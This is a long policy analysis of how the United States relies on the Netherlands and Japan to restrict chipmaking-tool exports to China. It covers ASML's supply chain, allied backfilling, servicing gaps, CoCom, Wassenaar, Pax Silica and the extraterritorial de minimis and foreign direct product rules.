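The Dutch government does not have complete control over lithography either. ASML needs parts that only American firms make, and many of its light sources come from Cymer, a Californian company owned by ASML. It also buys all of its critical optics from Zeiss in Germany. ASML told investors in its 2024 annual report that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for a long period.

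American AI companies, in turn, depend on the same supply chain. Nvidia and Google rely on TSMC, which needs ASML's EUV machines. Samsung, the next largest foundry, uses them too. If Washington cut ASML off from American parts, the factories that make Nvidia's chips would eventually stop getting new machines.

The Dutch government would do similar harm to ASML if it withheld those machines from TSMC. Both governments would do too much harm by carrying out their threats in full. Washington could more credibly threaten to hold up the parts that go into machines for China, since that would not affect TSMC's supply.

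### How backfilling weakens a ban

How much a ban achieves depends on how far other countries' firms backfill what American firms may no longer sell. Suppose that a Chinese factory plans to spend $1 billion on tools, of which $450 million would go to American firms. The Dutch share is mostly lithography. The United States then bans its firms from selling to the factory. In this invented example, the factory's spending in millions of dollars changes as follows:

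| Supplier | Before the ban | American ban, allies backfill | American ban, allies do not backfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Japanese firms | 200 | 420 | 200 |
| Dutch firms | 250 | 280 | 250 |
| Chinese firms | 100 | 230 | 260 |
| Tools the factory cannot replace | 0 | 70 | 290 |

When allies backfill, American firms lose $450 million of sales, but the factory goes short of only $70 million of tools. If the Japanese and Dutch firms instead hold their sales at the previous level, the shortage is four times as large. Allies can therefore make an American ban much more effective without giving up any existing business. Chinese firms gain in both cases, and their gains may matter more in the long run because they learn from each machine they install.

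The totals can be misleading because a production line needs every type of tool. Losing $70 million of extra etching machines would leave the factory running a little below capacity, while losing $70 million of inspection machines with no substitute might leave it struggling to make working chips at all. If the Netherlands alone withheld its lithography machines, the factory could not open, even though it would lose less equipment by value than under the American ban.

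### What Chinese factories bought after 2022

Chinese customs data seem to show allied firms replacing American ones on a large scale. In 2025, China imported about $2 billion of chipmaking tools directly from the United States, a third less than in 2024 and the least since 2017, according to Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain*. Between 2020 and 2025, China imported more than $42 billion of tools from Japan and $35 billion from the Netherlands.

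But these data record where each shipment began, and American toolmakers have moved much of their production to Southeast Asia. China's imports from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion in 2025, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. That was more than nine times the value of direct American shipments and not much less than the companies earned there in 2024. They had lost some Chinese customers but were still selling legally to many others.

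Company records are better evidence than customs data, and the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales figures from all five leading toolmakers for fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five firms in 2024, two-thirds more than in 2022. That was 39% of the firms' worldwide revenue. The committee did not independently verify the figures, and the companies' fiscal years do not line up. The committee did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

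The committee then looked at sales to "restricted" companies, meaning those on the Entity List, a Treasury list that limits investment or a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, and their known affiliates. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' sales to companies already on a list fell by 56%, to $786 million, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to them more than tripled. In 2024, ASML sold them $2.98 billion of equipment and Tokyo Electron $1.23 billion.

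Allied firms were clearly selling to customers that American firms had to turn away, but these figures overstate the backfilling. American sales to restricted companies fell by about $1 billion, while allied sales rose by at least $2.8 billion. Even allowing for growth that American firms missed, much of the allied increase probably did not replace American tools. Most of ASML's revenue, for example, comes from lithography, where it has no American competitor. Tokyo Electron's sales are a better guide to backfilling, though they include machines for applying resist, which Applied Materials does not make.

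Two other things inflated the increase. The list of restricted companies grew, so a customer such as the memory maker YMTC counted only after Washington listed it in December 2022. ASML's restricted sales would therefore have risen even if it had sold YMTC the same amount every year. Chinese customers were also buying more overall. Restricted companies' share of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's China revenue rose by half, so the two firms' total China revenue must have at least doubled. McGuire told Congress that the total had grown by only 50%, apparently confusing growth in the share with growth in revenue.

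American firms also found new customers. Lam's sales to listed companies fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, but it sold far more to companies that Washington had not yet listed. As a result, its sales to all companies listed by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that some of the companies not yet listed were stand-ins for listed ones. BIS also licensed some sales to SMIC. Between 2021 and 2024, it approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications and denied 22, though the approved sales were very unlikely to be for advanced tools. Even if Japan and the Netherlands had copied the American rules exactly, Chinese chipmakers could still have bought a great deal.

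### The servicing gap

Dutch and Japanese firms may still service tools in advanced Chinese fabs that American firms have had to leave. McGuire testified that their engineers worked on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities, helping to improve production as well as keep machines running. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites news reports that ASML was upgrading its repair centre in Beijing.

ASML sometimes needs American permission for this work. In 2023 and 2024, it applied for licences to send items from the United States to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers that the committee links to Huawei. BIS had approved none of the applications the committee examined. However, ASML can send most items from the Netherlands without American permission.

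ChinaTalk doubts that these fabs would stop within a year if ASML and Tokyo Electron withdrew. Its argument is convincing for routine maintenance, particularly since many of the local engineers may already work for Chinese subcontractors. Chinese chipmakers also take consumable parts from one machine to repair another, according to an industry executive who spoke to Nikkei Asia. This is easier because China has been buying more machines than it immediately needs.

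Lithography machines would be harder to maintain. ASML sends some specialists from abroad for difficult jobs, and replacement lasers come mainly from Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to supply some, but ChinaTalk found that nobody really knew how well this would work. Chinese toolmakers also lack optics as good as Zeiss's.

A complete shutdown within a year therefore seems unlikely, but output would probably fall, with the lithography machines affected first. McGuire predicted only that China's advanced production would degrade, and warned that it could otherwise continue at 7 nm for the foreseeable future. Even a modest decline could matter, because a slightly misaligned machine would reduce yields that are already low. The United States has already withdrawn its engineers, so any further decline depends on the Netherlands and Japan.

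### What each side counts as leakage

After a meeting of European trade ministers on 30 November 2026, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that Europe had effective export controls and "no leakage". The remark appears in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state news report that draws on Politico. He and the Americans are using "leakage" differently, so his remark may not contradict the American evidence.

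In late 2023, the Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's three best immersion models. Chinese orders for the two newest fell to zero in 2024, while Chinese orders for an older model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled. If leakage means that restricted goods reach China without permission, there was none here, because the Dutch stopped the sales they had restricted. But Chinese fabs can also use the 1980i to make 7 nm chips, at a lower yield, so an American official who wants to stop China from making those chips would count the legal sales as leakage.

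Almost all the gaps McGuire lists are of this second kind. He objects that allies let their firms service tools in advanced fabs, sell less advanced tools to those fabs and supply parts to Chinese toolmakers. None of this breaks Dutch or Japanese law. American critics also count some sales that US rules allow, since in 2025 the United States restricted the 1980i only for certain advanced fabs, not for all of China. McGuire wants both American and allied rules to change.

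It is harder to establish what happens to a machine after delivery. McGuire says that several new SMIC fabs, officially built for 28 nm chips, appear to be working on much more advanced ones, and the House Select Committee on the CCP suspects that China is diverting 1980i machines to advanced production. Such diversion would be closer to leakage in the European sense. However, neither has published proof, and Šefčovič could not easily show that every machine has stayed where ASML installed it. His statement plausibly describes what crosses the border legally, but it does not address the complaint that European law permits too much.

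### How fast China is replacing foreign tools

China's market for ordinary chipmaking tools is already moving away from foreign suppliers. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to the Japanese data in China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026), although TechInsights still ranked KLA fifth. Nikkei Asia reports that revenue at AMEC, which makes etching tools, more than quintupled between 2020 and 2025, and that revenue at Piotech, which makes deposition tools, grew 13-fold. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped* reports that more than 30% of the country's equipment is Chinese-made. That compares with 14% in 2023, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

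The five largest Japanese toolmakers' sales to China fell by 10% in the year to March 2026, the first drop on record, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026). If Japanese firms were still replacing American ones on a large scale, those sales would probably be rising. China's share of ASML's sales also fell, from about 29% in 2025 to 16% in the first half of 2026, though a share can fall simply because sales elsewhere grow faster. Chinese firms now seem to be taking much of the business that American firms lost.

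Chinese toolmakers still have important weaknesses. In November 2025, McGuire estimated that a fab using only Chinese tools could probably make nothing better than 90 nm chips, a technology from 2004. Aishengna's machines could improve that considerably if they pass their tests at 28 nm. Chinese tools also contain many foreign parts. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other firms, and Japan and the United States are the largest suppliers of the more complex ones. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that "Europe and Japan can backfill" many American parts when those are unavailable. An allied ban on parts might therefore slow Chinese toolmakers more than another ban on finished etching machines.

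The controls may have sped up this replacement. Reinsch (2024) argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that they encourage China to develop its own tools and to buy from third countries. The House Select Committee on the CCP replies, as Anthropic does, that Beijing's effort began years before the broad restrictions, and adds that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much money as they can use. Both arguments can be partly right. Beijing wanted Chinese tools anyway, but a chipmaker that could buy from Lam had little reason to risk its production on an unproven Chinese machine. After a ban, it had to take that risk, and the toolmaker gained a customer who could help it improve. Nobody can say how much this sped up the replacement. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against using a few anecdotes to judge what would have happened without controls.

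The committee instead concludes from the same process that if the United States and its allies restrict only a few types of tool, Chinese toolmakers can replace them one at a time while their customers keep running on foreign equipment. It wants a much wider ban so that China would have to replace everything at once. That might work better, but it would make Washington more dependent on allies, because the ban would have to cover lithography machines that American firms do not make.

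The Biden administration seems to have judged about correctly how much the United States could do alone. It thought that the United States could reshape China's chip industry alone at first but would need the Netherlands and Japan for lasting success, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a CSIS commentary reposted by 6do.world. Washington can still withhold Nvidia's chips alone, and its early restrictions on chipmaking tools slowed SMIC. But Chinese firms are replacing American etching and deposition tools, and the machines they cannot yet replace come mainly from ASML. The second premise is therefore sound for chipmaking, and will probably remain so as long as China needs foreign lithography. It means the United States needs Dutch and Japanese firms to stop selling to China. Their governments might agree to this, or Washington might try to force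 it.

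## Coordination by agreement: what allies have accepted and on what terms

To help the United States, the Dutch and Japanese governments have to stop sales worth billions of dollars to some of their largest companies. A government that is free to refuse will weigh an export control's benefits against its costs.

### When an ally will join

As a simple rule, an ally joins if the security benefit plus any compensation exceeds the lost sales plus the retaliation it expects:

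S + C > L + R

The security benefit, S, is the extra safety an ally gets by joining. It depends on how much the ally fears what China would do with better chips, and on how much the ally's participation would slow China. The Netherlands can stop China from getting EUV machines without help from other countries, but a Japanese ban on etching tools achieves much less if Chinese factories can buy them elsewhere. Washington can raise S by sharing intelligence about military uses and by bringing in other suppliers. It lowers S if it sells China similar capabilities itself, or if the control seems meant to increase American companies' market share, which does little for Dutch security.

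Compensation, C, is anything of value that the ally receives for joining, such as money, access to technology or relief from other American rules. Promised compensation is worth less to the ally if it doubts that the next president will keep the promise.

Lost sales, L, should be measured in profit, because a company that doesn't sell a machine also saves the cost of building it. L also includes future losses, for example if Chinese customers get used to Chinese tools and never come back. Washington can lower L by asking for a narrow control, but acting first can raise it. After the American ban of 2022, for example, Tokyo Electron could sell to customers that American companies could no longer supply, so the Japanese government had more to give up by joining.

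Expected retaliation, R, is the chance that China will retaliate multiplied by the damage the retaliation would do. Washington can reduce R by keeping an agreement quiet or getting several allies to act on the same day. American officials probably increase R when they publicly celebrate the agreement as a step towards beating China.

Suppose a control would bring an ally $2 billion worth of security and cost its firms $1.5 billion in profit. The ally sees a one-in-four chance of retaliation that would cost $4 billion, so R, the expected cost of retaliation, is $1 billion. The total cost is $2.5 billion, and the ally refuses. Washington could offer a little over $500 million in compensation, or it could persuade enough other countries to join that the chance of retaliation falls to one in ten. R would then be $400 million and the total cost $1.9 billion, so the ally would join without compensation.

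No ministry can put a reliable dollar figure on security. The whole country shares the security benefit of export controls, while a few companies bear most of the lost sales and have a strong reason to lobby against the controls. The rule is still useful because an ally can apply it to each product separately. For example, it might stop selling the newest machines but keep selling older ones and servicing both.

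The rule assumes that an ally loses nothing by refusing. If Washington threatens a penalty, the ally may sign an agreement it would otherwise have rejected. This makes the record since 2022 hard to interpret, because the United States could already use its foreign direct product rule against some allied exports while it was negotiating.

### CoCom and the Cold War bargain

Western governments coordinated their export controls for more than four decades through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its European allies set it up in Paris in 1949 to keep military and industrial technology from the Soviet bloc. Japan joined in 1952, and CoCom eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. They never signed a treaty. Delegates agreed on lists of arms, nuclear goods and industrial products, and each government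 enforced the lists under its own law.

A member generally needed every other member's consent to sell the most sensitive listed products to a Soviet-bloc country. The procedure also let members request exceptions without leaving the system, and by the late 1970s the United States was requesting more of them than any other member.

Nearly every term in the decision rule favoured joining. Western European governments feared a Soviet invasion, and American troops and Marshall Plan aid gave them a great deal in return. Their trade with the Soviet bloc was small, and Moscow had few ways to hurt their economies. They also risked losing American aid if they refused, because the Battle Act of 1951 required the president to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods, though the law allowed waivers and presidents used them.

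Even so, Washington got less than it wanted. The Europeans insisted on more trade once the worst tension had passed, and members cut the lists sharply in 1954. During the Korean War, members had adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to trade with China and saw little sense in denying it goods that Moscow could buy and pass on. In 1957 Britain announced that it would drop the extra restrictions, and most other members followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China for more than a decade afterwards. Britain still feared communism and remained in the alliance, but it no longer thought the extra restrictions were worth the lost trade.

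CoCom also had trouble with firms that cheated, and it took pressure as well as a shared enemy to hold it together. Between 1982 and 1984, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines, with controllers from Norway's Kongsberg, that could shape quieter submarine propellers. After the sales became public in 1987, Congress barred the companies responsible from the American market for three years, and Japan strengthened its export law.

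The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and CoCom's members dissolved the committee in March 1994. China would be a much harder target for a similar committee because the largest toolmakers depend heavily on Chinese customers and China controls minerals that its rivals need. To create a new CoCom, the United States would have to offer allies much more than the old one did, or convince them that China poses a danger comparable to that of the Soviet Union.

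### Why one member can block Wassenaar

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members. They include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Russia, but not China or Taiwan. The arrangement is not directed at any country. Members agree on lists of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but each government decides for itself which export licences to grant.

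CoCom's unanimity rule let any member block another member's sale of a listed product. Wassenaar also requires unanimity, but for adding products to the list rather than for approving sales, so a single ally can block a proposed control and no member can veto another's exports.

Russia's membership makes this worse. BIS had promised to replace its October 2022 controls if an international regime adopted controls of its own, but Russia, after invading Ukraine, had no reason to help Washington restrict China. Kendler (2023), who ran export administration at BIS, told Congress in December 2023 that BIS was still making proposals to the regimes as part of its work on China. Other governments have since started to adopt controls outside Wassenaar. In September 2025 the European Commission added several technologies, including some chipmaking equipment, to the EU's common control list after Russia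 had blocked agreement.

Wassenaar's existing lists still matter. They already covered EUV machines when China tried to buy one, so the Dutch government had a legal basis to require a licence without creating a new rule.

### The EUV licence that the Dutch did not renew

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, and the Dutch government licensed the export. The licence expired in mid-2019, before ASML had shipped the machine. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had been pressing the Dutch since 2018 to stop the sale, and that the White House had given Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on the possible consequences during his visit in July 2019. The Dutch government did not renew the licence.

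Washington got what it asked for, and the Netherlands gave up little. ASML could build only a few dozen EUV machines a year and had eager buyers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. No other company could sell SMIC a substitute, so the Dutch decision was sure to have an effect. The government also avoided announcing a ban on China. Formally, it had just not issued a licence, which was less provocative to Beijing.

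The Dutch did not similarly restrict immersion DUV machines, which were earning ASML far more in China. They have kept their EUV restriction for seven years, through several Dutch governments and three American administrations. In June 2026 the United States accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China. ASML denied it, and nobody had made any evidence public, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Without such evidence, EUV is the best example of a control that an ally adopted by agreement and has kept.

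### The understanding of January 2023

After October 2022 Washington asked for much more. It wanted Japan and the Netherlands to match its new controls on chipmaking tools and servicing. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in November 2022 that her country would not copy the American measures one for one. According to Park, some Japanese politicians and executives worried that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that depended on Chinese customers.

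Officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in Washington on 27 January 2023 but published no text. Secrecy probably made it easier for Japan and the Netherlands to agree, because neither had to present its decision as a favour to the United States. But outsiders do not know what each government promised, so they cannot tell whether a gap in the Dutch rules breaks the understanding or was part of it.

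Japan went first, announcing controls on 23 types of equipment in March 2023 through its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The controls took effect on 23 July. They covered tools for cleaning, deposition, etching and inspection as well as lithography, so they reached well beyond the machines in which Japan had no competitors. Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but the procedure was simpler for 42 friendly countries and regions, which did not include China.

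The Dutch rule, which took effect on 1 September 2023, was narrower. It required a licence to export ASML's newer immersion machines, from the NXT:2000i upwards, and certain deposition tools. ASML already had licences to ship the immersion machines until the end of the year. Shortly before they expired, the Dutch government revoked part of one, which affected a few Chinese customers.

Neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as the target. Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, denied that the measures were aimed at any particular country, and Dutch trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher's letter to parliament in March 2023 did not mention China. The Dutch wording was partly a matter of law, since EU countries can require licences for products missing from the common EU list only if they justify this on grounds such as public security. Leaving China unnamed was also a way to reduce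 the risk of retaliation, because China would have to punish the Netherlands for a rule that applied equally to other countries.

A rule that names no country also gives officials more discretion. The United States had told exporters that it would apply a presumption of denial to most license applications for China. The Dutch and Japanese governments required companies to apply for licenses but did not state publicly how they would decide. Two countries can therefore control the same machine but make different licensing decisions, and outsiders may learn of the difference only when a company reports its sales.

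Schreinemacher said the Dutch controls were meant to keep Dutch products out of undesirable military uses, avoid long-term strategic dependence on other countries and preserve Dutch technological leadership. All three goals overlap with American aims, but none requires the United States to win an AI race, and Dutch leadership may conflict with American dominance. The agreement was probably possible because the Netherlands could support a control on the newest lithography machines for its own reasons, without accepting all of Washington's plan for China.

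Neither allied government adopted a servicing ban or a general ban on supplying advanced Chinese fabs. A servicing ban would have cost more than a limit on new sales, because it would have ended income from machines already sold and left customers with expensive equipment they could not maintain. It would also have been harder to present to Beijing as a neutral rule about technology.

### Who decides on older machines

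The Netherlands' 2023 rule did not cover ASML's older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over sales of them to certain advanced Chinese fabs because they contained American parts, so for almost a year ASML needed Washington's permission to sell some of them from the Netherlands.

In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own export licenses for the two models. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said technological advances had increased the security risks of exporting them. ASML now applied to The Hague instead of Washington. It described the change as technical and did not expect it to affect its finances.

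The change formally brought the Netherlands into closer alignment with the United States, because it now controlled machines that it had previously left uncontrolled. But it also took the decision on these sales back from American officials, and it could still allow them by granting licences. The Dutch government probably wanted both closer alignment and control over the decision. The change let Washington cite a stricter Dutch rule while the Dutch government could show that it had made its own decision, and it cost ASML very little.

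The United States formalised this bargain in December 2024, when it extended its controls to more chipmaking tools made abroad. After months of talks, BIS exempted exports from countries it treated as having comparable controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. The rule still covered tools from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel. Companies in exempt countries could deal only with their own government, which kept control of the licences.

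This exemption is the closest Washington has come so far to offering a standard reward for joining. BIS also did not insist on identical rules, since it exempted both countries even though neither had a servicing ban. But the exemption spared them a burden that the United States was imposing at the same moment, so an official in The Hague could see it as a withheld penalty as much as a reward. It is also insecure, because BIS can remove a country from the exempt list by amending its own regulation.

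In January 2025, after receiving the exemption, the Dutch announced licence requirements for more types of measuring and inspection equipment, which took effect that April. This shows that an ally can keep tightening its own controls after being exempted from the American ones, though it does not prove that the exemption caused the Dutch to do so.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The second Trump administration sought agreement mainly through a much broader partnership, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to cover the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed first, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and the partnership had 25 signatories by August 2026. Taiwan was only a guest in the early months, despite TSMC's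 importance.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* mentions neither China nor export controls, though some accounts describe the partnership as an export control agreement. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*, for example, calls it an initiative to coordinate supply chains and export controls against China. In the declaration, members "encourage" joint projects, "seek" trusted networks and "endeavor" to give partners access to AI technology. The closest they come to export controls is recognising the importance of cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", meaning the policies each member already has.

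Analysts of the pact mostly agree that it adds no new controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found no licensing requirements attached to it. *Pax Silica*, by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, calls the pact a non-binding declaration of intent that neither creates nor removes any instrument between states. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads the initiative, gave few details when reporters asked what signatories would have to do, according to Science|Business, a European news service on research policy. When an Australian journalist asked whether signatories would have to cut exports to China, he did not answer directly.

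A government therefore seems to lose almost nothing by signing. It gives up no sales and gives China little reason to retaliate, so even a small chance of investment or American goodwill should be enough to justify signing. Yet the Netherlands attended the launch and did not sign for six months.

The Dutch government says it waited because it wanted to move together with its European partners. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma called that coordination crucially important, Gore-Langton reports. Waiting makes sense for a small country with one very valuable company, because both Washington and Beijing would find it harder to single out the Netherlands within a group.

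Europe as a whole had other reasons to hesitate. Helberg spoke of real differences with the EU over how to approach AI and software, and said that participating countries must be "fundamentally aligned with the United States on broader geopolitical issues". Julia Hess, who studies the chip industry at the Berlin think tank Interface, thought Washington was pressing the EU to relax its technology rules as a condition of joining. President Trump was also threatening to take over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an EU member. It is unclear whether the EU stayed out or the Americans kept it out, and Science|Business considered both possible.

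France further delayed the EU's entry into the pact. On 27 March 2026 the member states failed to authorise the Commission to open negotiations because France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *France requests more time to authorise European Commission*. French critics called the pact a form of colonisation, complaining that it would tie the EU to American technology just as the EU was trying to depend less on foreign suppliers.

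This opposition shows that governments care about control over their own laws, even when giving some of it up would lose them no sales. The decision rule doesn't account for this concern, which also helps explain the Dutch decision to license older immersion machines in 2024. If allies value their autonomy, language about American dominance makes them less willing to cooperate, and they can still resist a pact that costs their companies nothing.

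The Netherlands eventually signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 23 June 2026, and the European Commission announced its signature for the EU two days later (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Government of the Netherlands (2026) said it expected more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a stronger trading position, but it announced no new limit on exports. Sjoerdsma, who signed for the Netherlands, had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the Dutch cabinet hoped to present itself as a reliable partner and so convince Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough.

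The signature is therefore weak evidence of whether the Netherlands will restrict exports further. Signing may even have been a way to avoid further restrictions. The Dutch government could show loyalty without limiting ASML's sales, and the administration could announce that the home of the world's most important lithography company had joined its alliance. The value of such a pact to the United States depends on what its members do after signing.

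### The San Francisco Declaration

Washington tried to take that next step on 15 November 2026, when it and nine other Pax Silica members, including Japan and South Korea, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed to cooperate more closely in protecting "sensitive technology", which covers software, materials and know-how as well as the parts and equipment used to produce them. The declaration also covers critical infrastructure such as ports, power systems and communications networks. Helberg said the declaration mattered because members now treated the security of these technologies and infrastructure as a shared responsibility, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

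The members planned five working groups, one of them on technology security. They did not agree on a common control list or on binding limits on exports to China, though the working groups could produce both later. A definition of sensitive technology that includes production equipment would cover ASML's machines. For now, each government can decide what protecting them requires.

European governments objected to the text's vague definitions, its wording on superintelligence and the risk that it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Vague definitions are more worrying in a declaration about protecting technology than in one about prosperity, because a partner that has accepted the general principle may later find it awkward to refuse a particular control.

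The Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the Commission were expected to sign within days. But de Leeuw and Rezvani, who oppose the pact, noted in *Nederland slaapwandelt de Amerikaanse AI-hegemonie in*, an opinion piece written ahead of a parliamentary debate on 10 December, that the Dutch had still not signed. They point out that the pact is a declaration, not a treaty, so the Dutch parliament has no vote on it, and that Helberg published an essay attacking digital sovereignty as a trap on the day the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. Soon afterwards, the Dutch cabinet sent parliament a strategy for strengthening digital sovereignty. A government can sign both documents, but Helberg was making it harder for Dutch ministers to defend the partnership at home.

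### What agreement has delivered, and how fast

The United States has obtained its most important controls by agreement. China cannot buy EUV machines or ASML's best immersion machines, and Japan restricts a wide range of other tools. An American ban alone could not have achieved this. The allies accepted these controls while two American administrations were openly seeking a lead over China, which is evidence that pursuing victory does not make cooperation impossible.

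But agreement has been slow. The October 2022 rule gives a common starting point:

| Step | Date | Months after the US rule |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding between the three governments | 27 January 2023 | 4 |
| Japanese controls take effect | 23 July 2023 | 9½ |
| Dutch controls take effect | 1 September 2023 | 11 |
| Last Dutch licences for newer immersion machines expire | End of 2023 | 15 |
| Dutch licensing of older immersion machines | September 2024 | 23 |
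| Dutch licensing of more inspection tools | April 2025 | 30 |
| Dutch or Japanese ban on servicing advanced fabs | None by December 2026 | More than 49 |

Chinese buyers could use the delay to stock up. ASML reported that China accounted for 46% of its machine sales in the third quarter of 2023, up from 8% in the first. The company said it was mostly filling older orders for less advanced machines, so the rush to beat the deadline explains only part of the increase. Still, each machine that arrived before the rules changed can keep making chips for many years.

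A year or more is not long for three democracies to write compatible laws, and a faster American rule would not have stopped ASML's sales if the Dutch had refused to cooperate. The delay matters more if victory depends on the next two or three years, because someone who expects a decisive AI system by 2028 can't wait 23 months for each new control. An official who wants to keep China behind in chipmaking for decades can accept the delay in return for rules that last.

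The allies have been most willing to restrict new machines that China could not easily replace and least willing to stop servicing old ones. This is roughly what the decision rule predicts, because restricting new EUV machines offered a large security benefit and did little harm, while a servicing ban would hurt existing customers and invite retaliation. The threat of American jurisdiction may have helped to secure the later Dutch rules, so we cannot tell from the record how much the allies would have accepted freely.

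The allies have received intelligence, consultation and an exemption from American rules, but no public scheme compensates them for lost sales. Park argues that the United States must acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of its controls if it wants allies to sustain them. The allies agreed first to the measures that cost them least, and a ban on servicing chipmaking machines in China, or on selling older models anywhere in the country, would cost the Netherlands and Japan much more than anything they have accepted so far.

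## Extraterritorial control: how US rules reach goods made abroad

If an ally refuses to restrict an export, the United States may still be able to restrict it. It claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make abroad and ship from their own countries, because the goods contain American parts or were made with American technology. This is called extraterritorial control. These rules are the main legal means the United States has to compel allies, and the third premise of the argument is that it cannot compel their lasting cooperation without unacceptable consequences.

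### American parts: the de minimis rule

The de minimis rule covers foreign products that contain American parts. An exporter adds up the value of the controlled American parts, meaning those that would need a licence if shipped to the same destination on their own, and divides it by the value of the finished product. For most destinations, including China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally claims authority only above 25%. The limit is 10% for a few embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea.

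The 25% limit protected ASML from American export controls for years. When American officials wanted to stop the sale of an EUV machine to China, the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that its American content was below the limit, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The machine cost $150 million, so it could have contained up to $37.5 million of controlled American parts without coming under American law. Washington had no legal basis for ordering ASML to stop the sale, so it had to persuade the Dutch government to block it.

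BIS can lower the limit for particular products, even to zero. In October 2023 it set the limit at zero for ASML's older immersion machines bound for factories that make advanced processors, so a single controlled American part was enough to bring a machine under US rules. But the rule exempted machines from any country that had put them on its own control list. Japan had done so that July, so Nikon's machines were exempt from the start. The Netherlands did so in September 2024, which returned the decision on ASML's sales from the US government to the Dutch government.

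### American technology: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts at all. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an exporter has to work through three questions:

1. Did the maker produce the item directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment came from such technology?
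2. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that the item is going to a country or company that the rule covers?
3. If so, does this particular shipment need a licence?

Essential equipment includes testing machines and there is no minimum share, so a single American inspection tool can bring the chips made by a foundry in Taiwan within the rule. The rule has many versions, each with its own list of products and buyers. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that publishes guidance for exporters, counted 11 versions in October 2026.

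In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended this reasoning in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), claiming authority over certain chipmaking tools that merely contain a chip or other item made with American equipment. It also told exporters to presume that every chip was made with at least one American tool, because American tools are so common in chip factories.

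Suppose KLA designs an inspection machine in California, a Taiwanese foundry uses the machine to make a simple control chip, and ASML puts the chip into a lithography machine in the Netherlands. The United States can then claim authority over the lithography machine. ASML could try to show the presumption was wrong, but it would have to trace every chip in the lithography machine back to the factory that made it.

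### One Dutch machine under each test

In a hypothetical case, ASML wants to ship an NXT:1980i, one of its older immersion machines, from the Netherlands to an advanced SMIC fab. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that Chinese buyers acquired about 90 immersion machines in 2024 for $5–7 billion, so a price of $60 million is realistic. ASML does not publish the American share of its machines, but Bits&Chips (2023), a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the share was below 25%. This example assumes that the machine contains $9 million of controlled American parts, or 15% of its price.

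| Test | Result for this machine | American licence needed for shipment from the Netherlands? |
|---|---|---|
| Are more than 25% of its parts, by value, controlled and American? | No, so it is outside US authority | No |
| Does it contain any controlled American part? (zero limit of 2023) | Yes | Not since the Netherlands began to license it in 2024 |
| Did ASML make it directly from listed American technology or software? | Unclear without ASML's records | No, because of the December 2024 exemption |
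| Does it contain any chip made with American tools? | Presumably yes | No, because of the same exemption |

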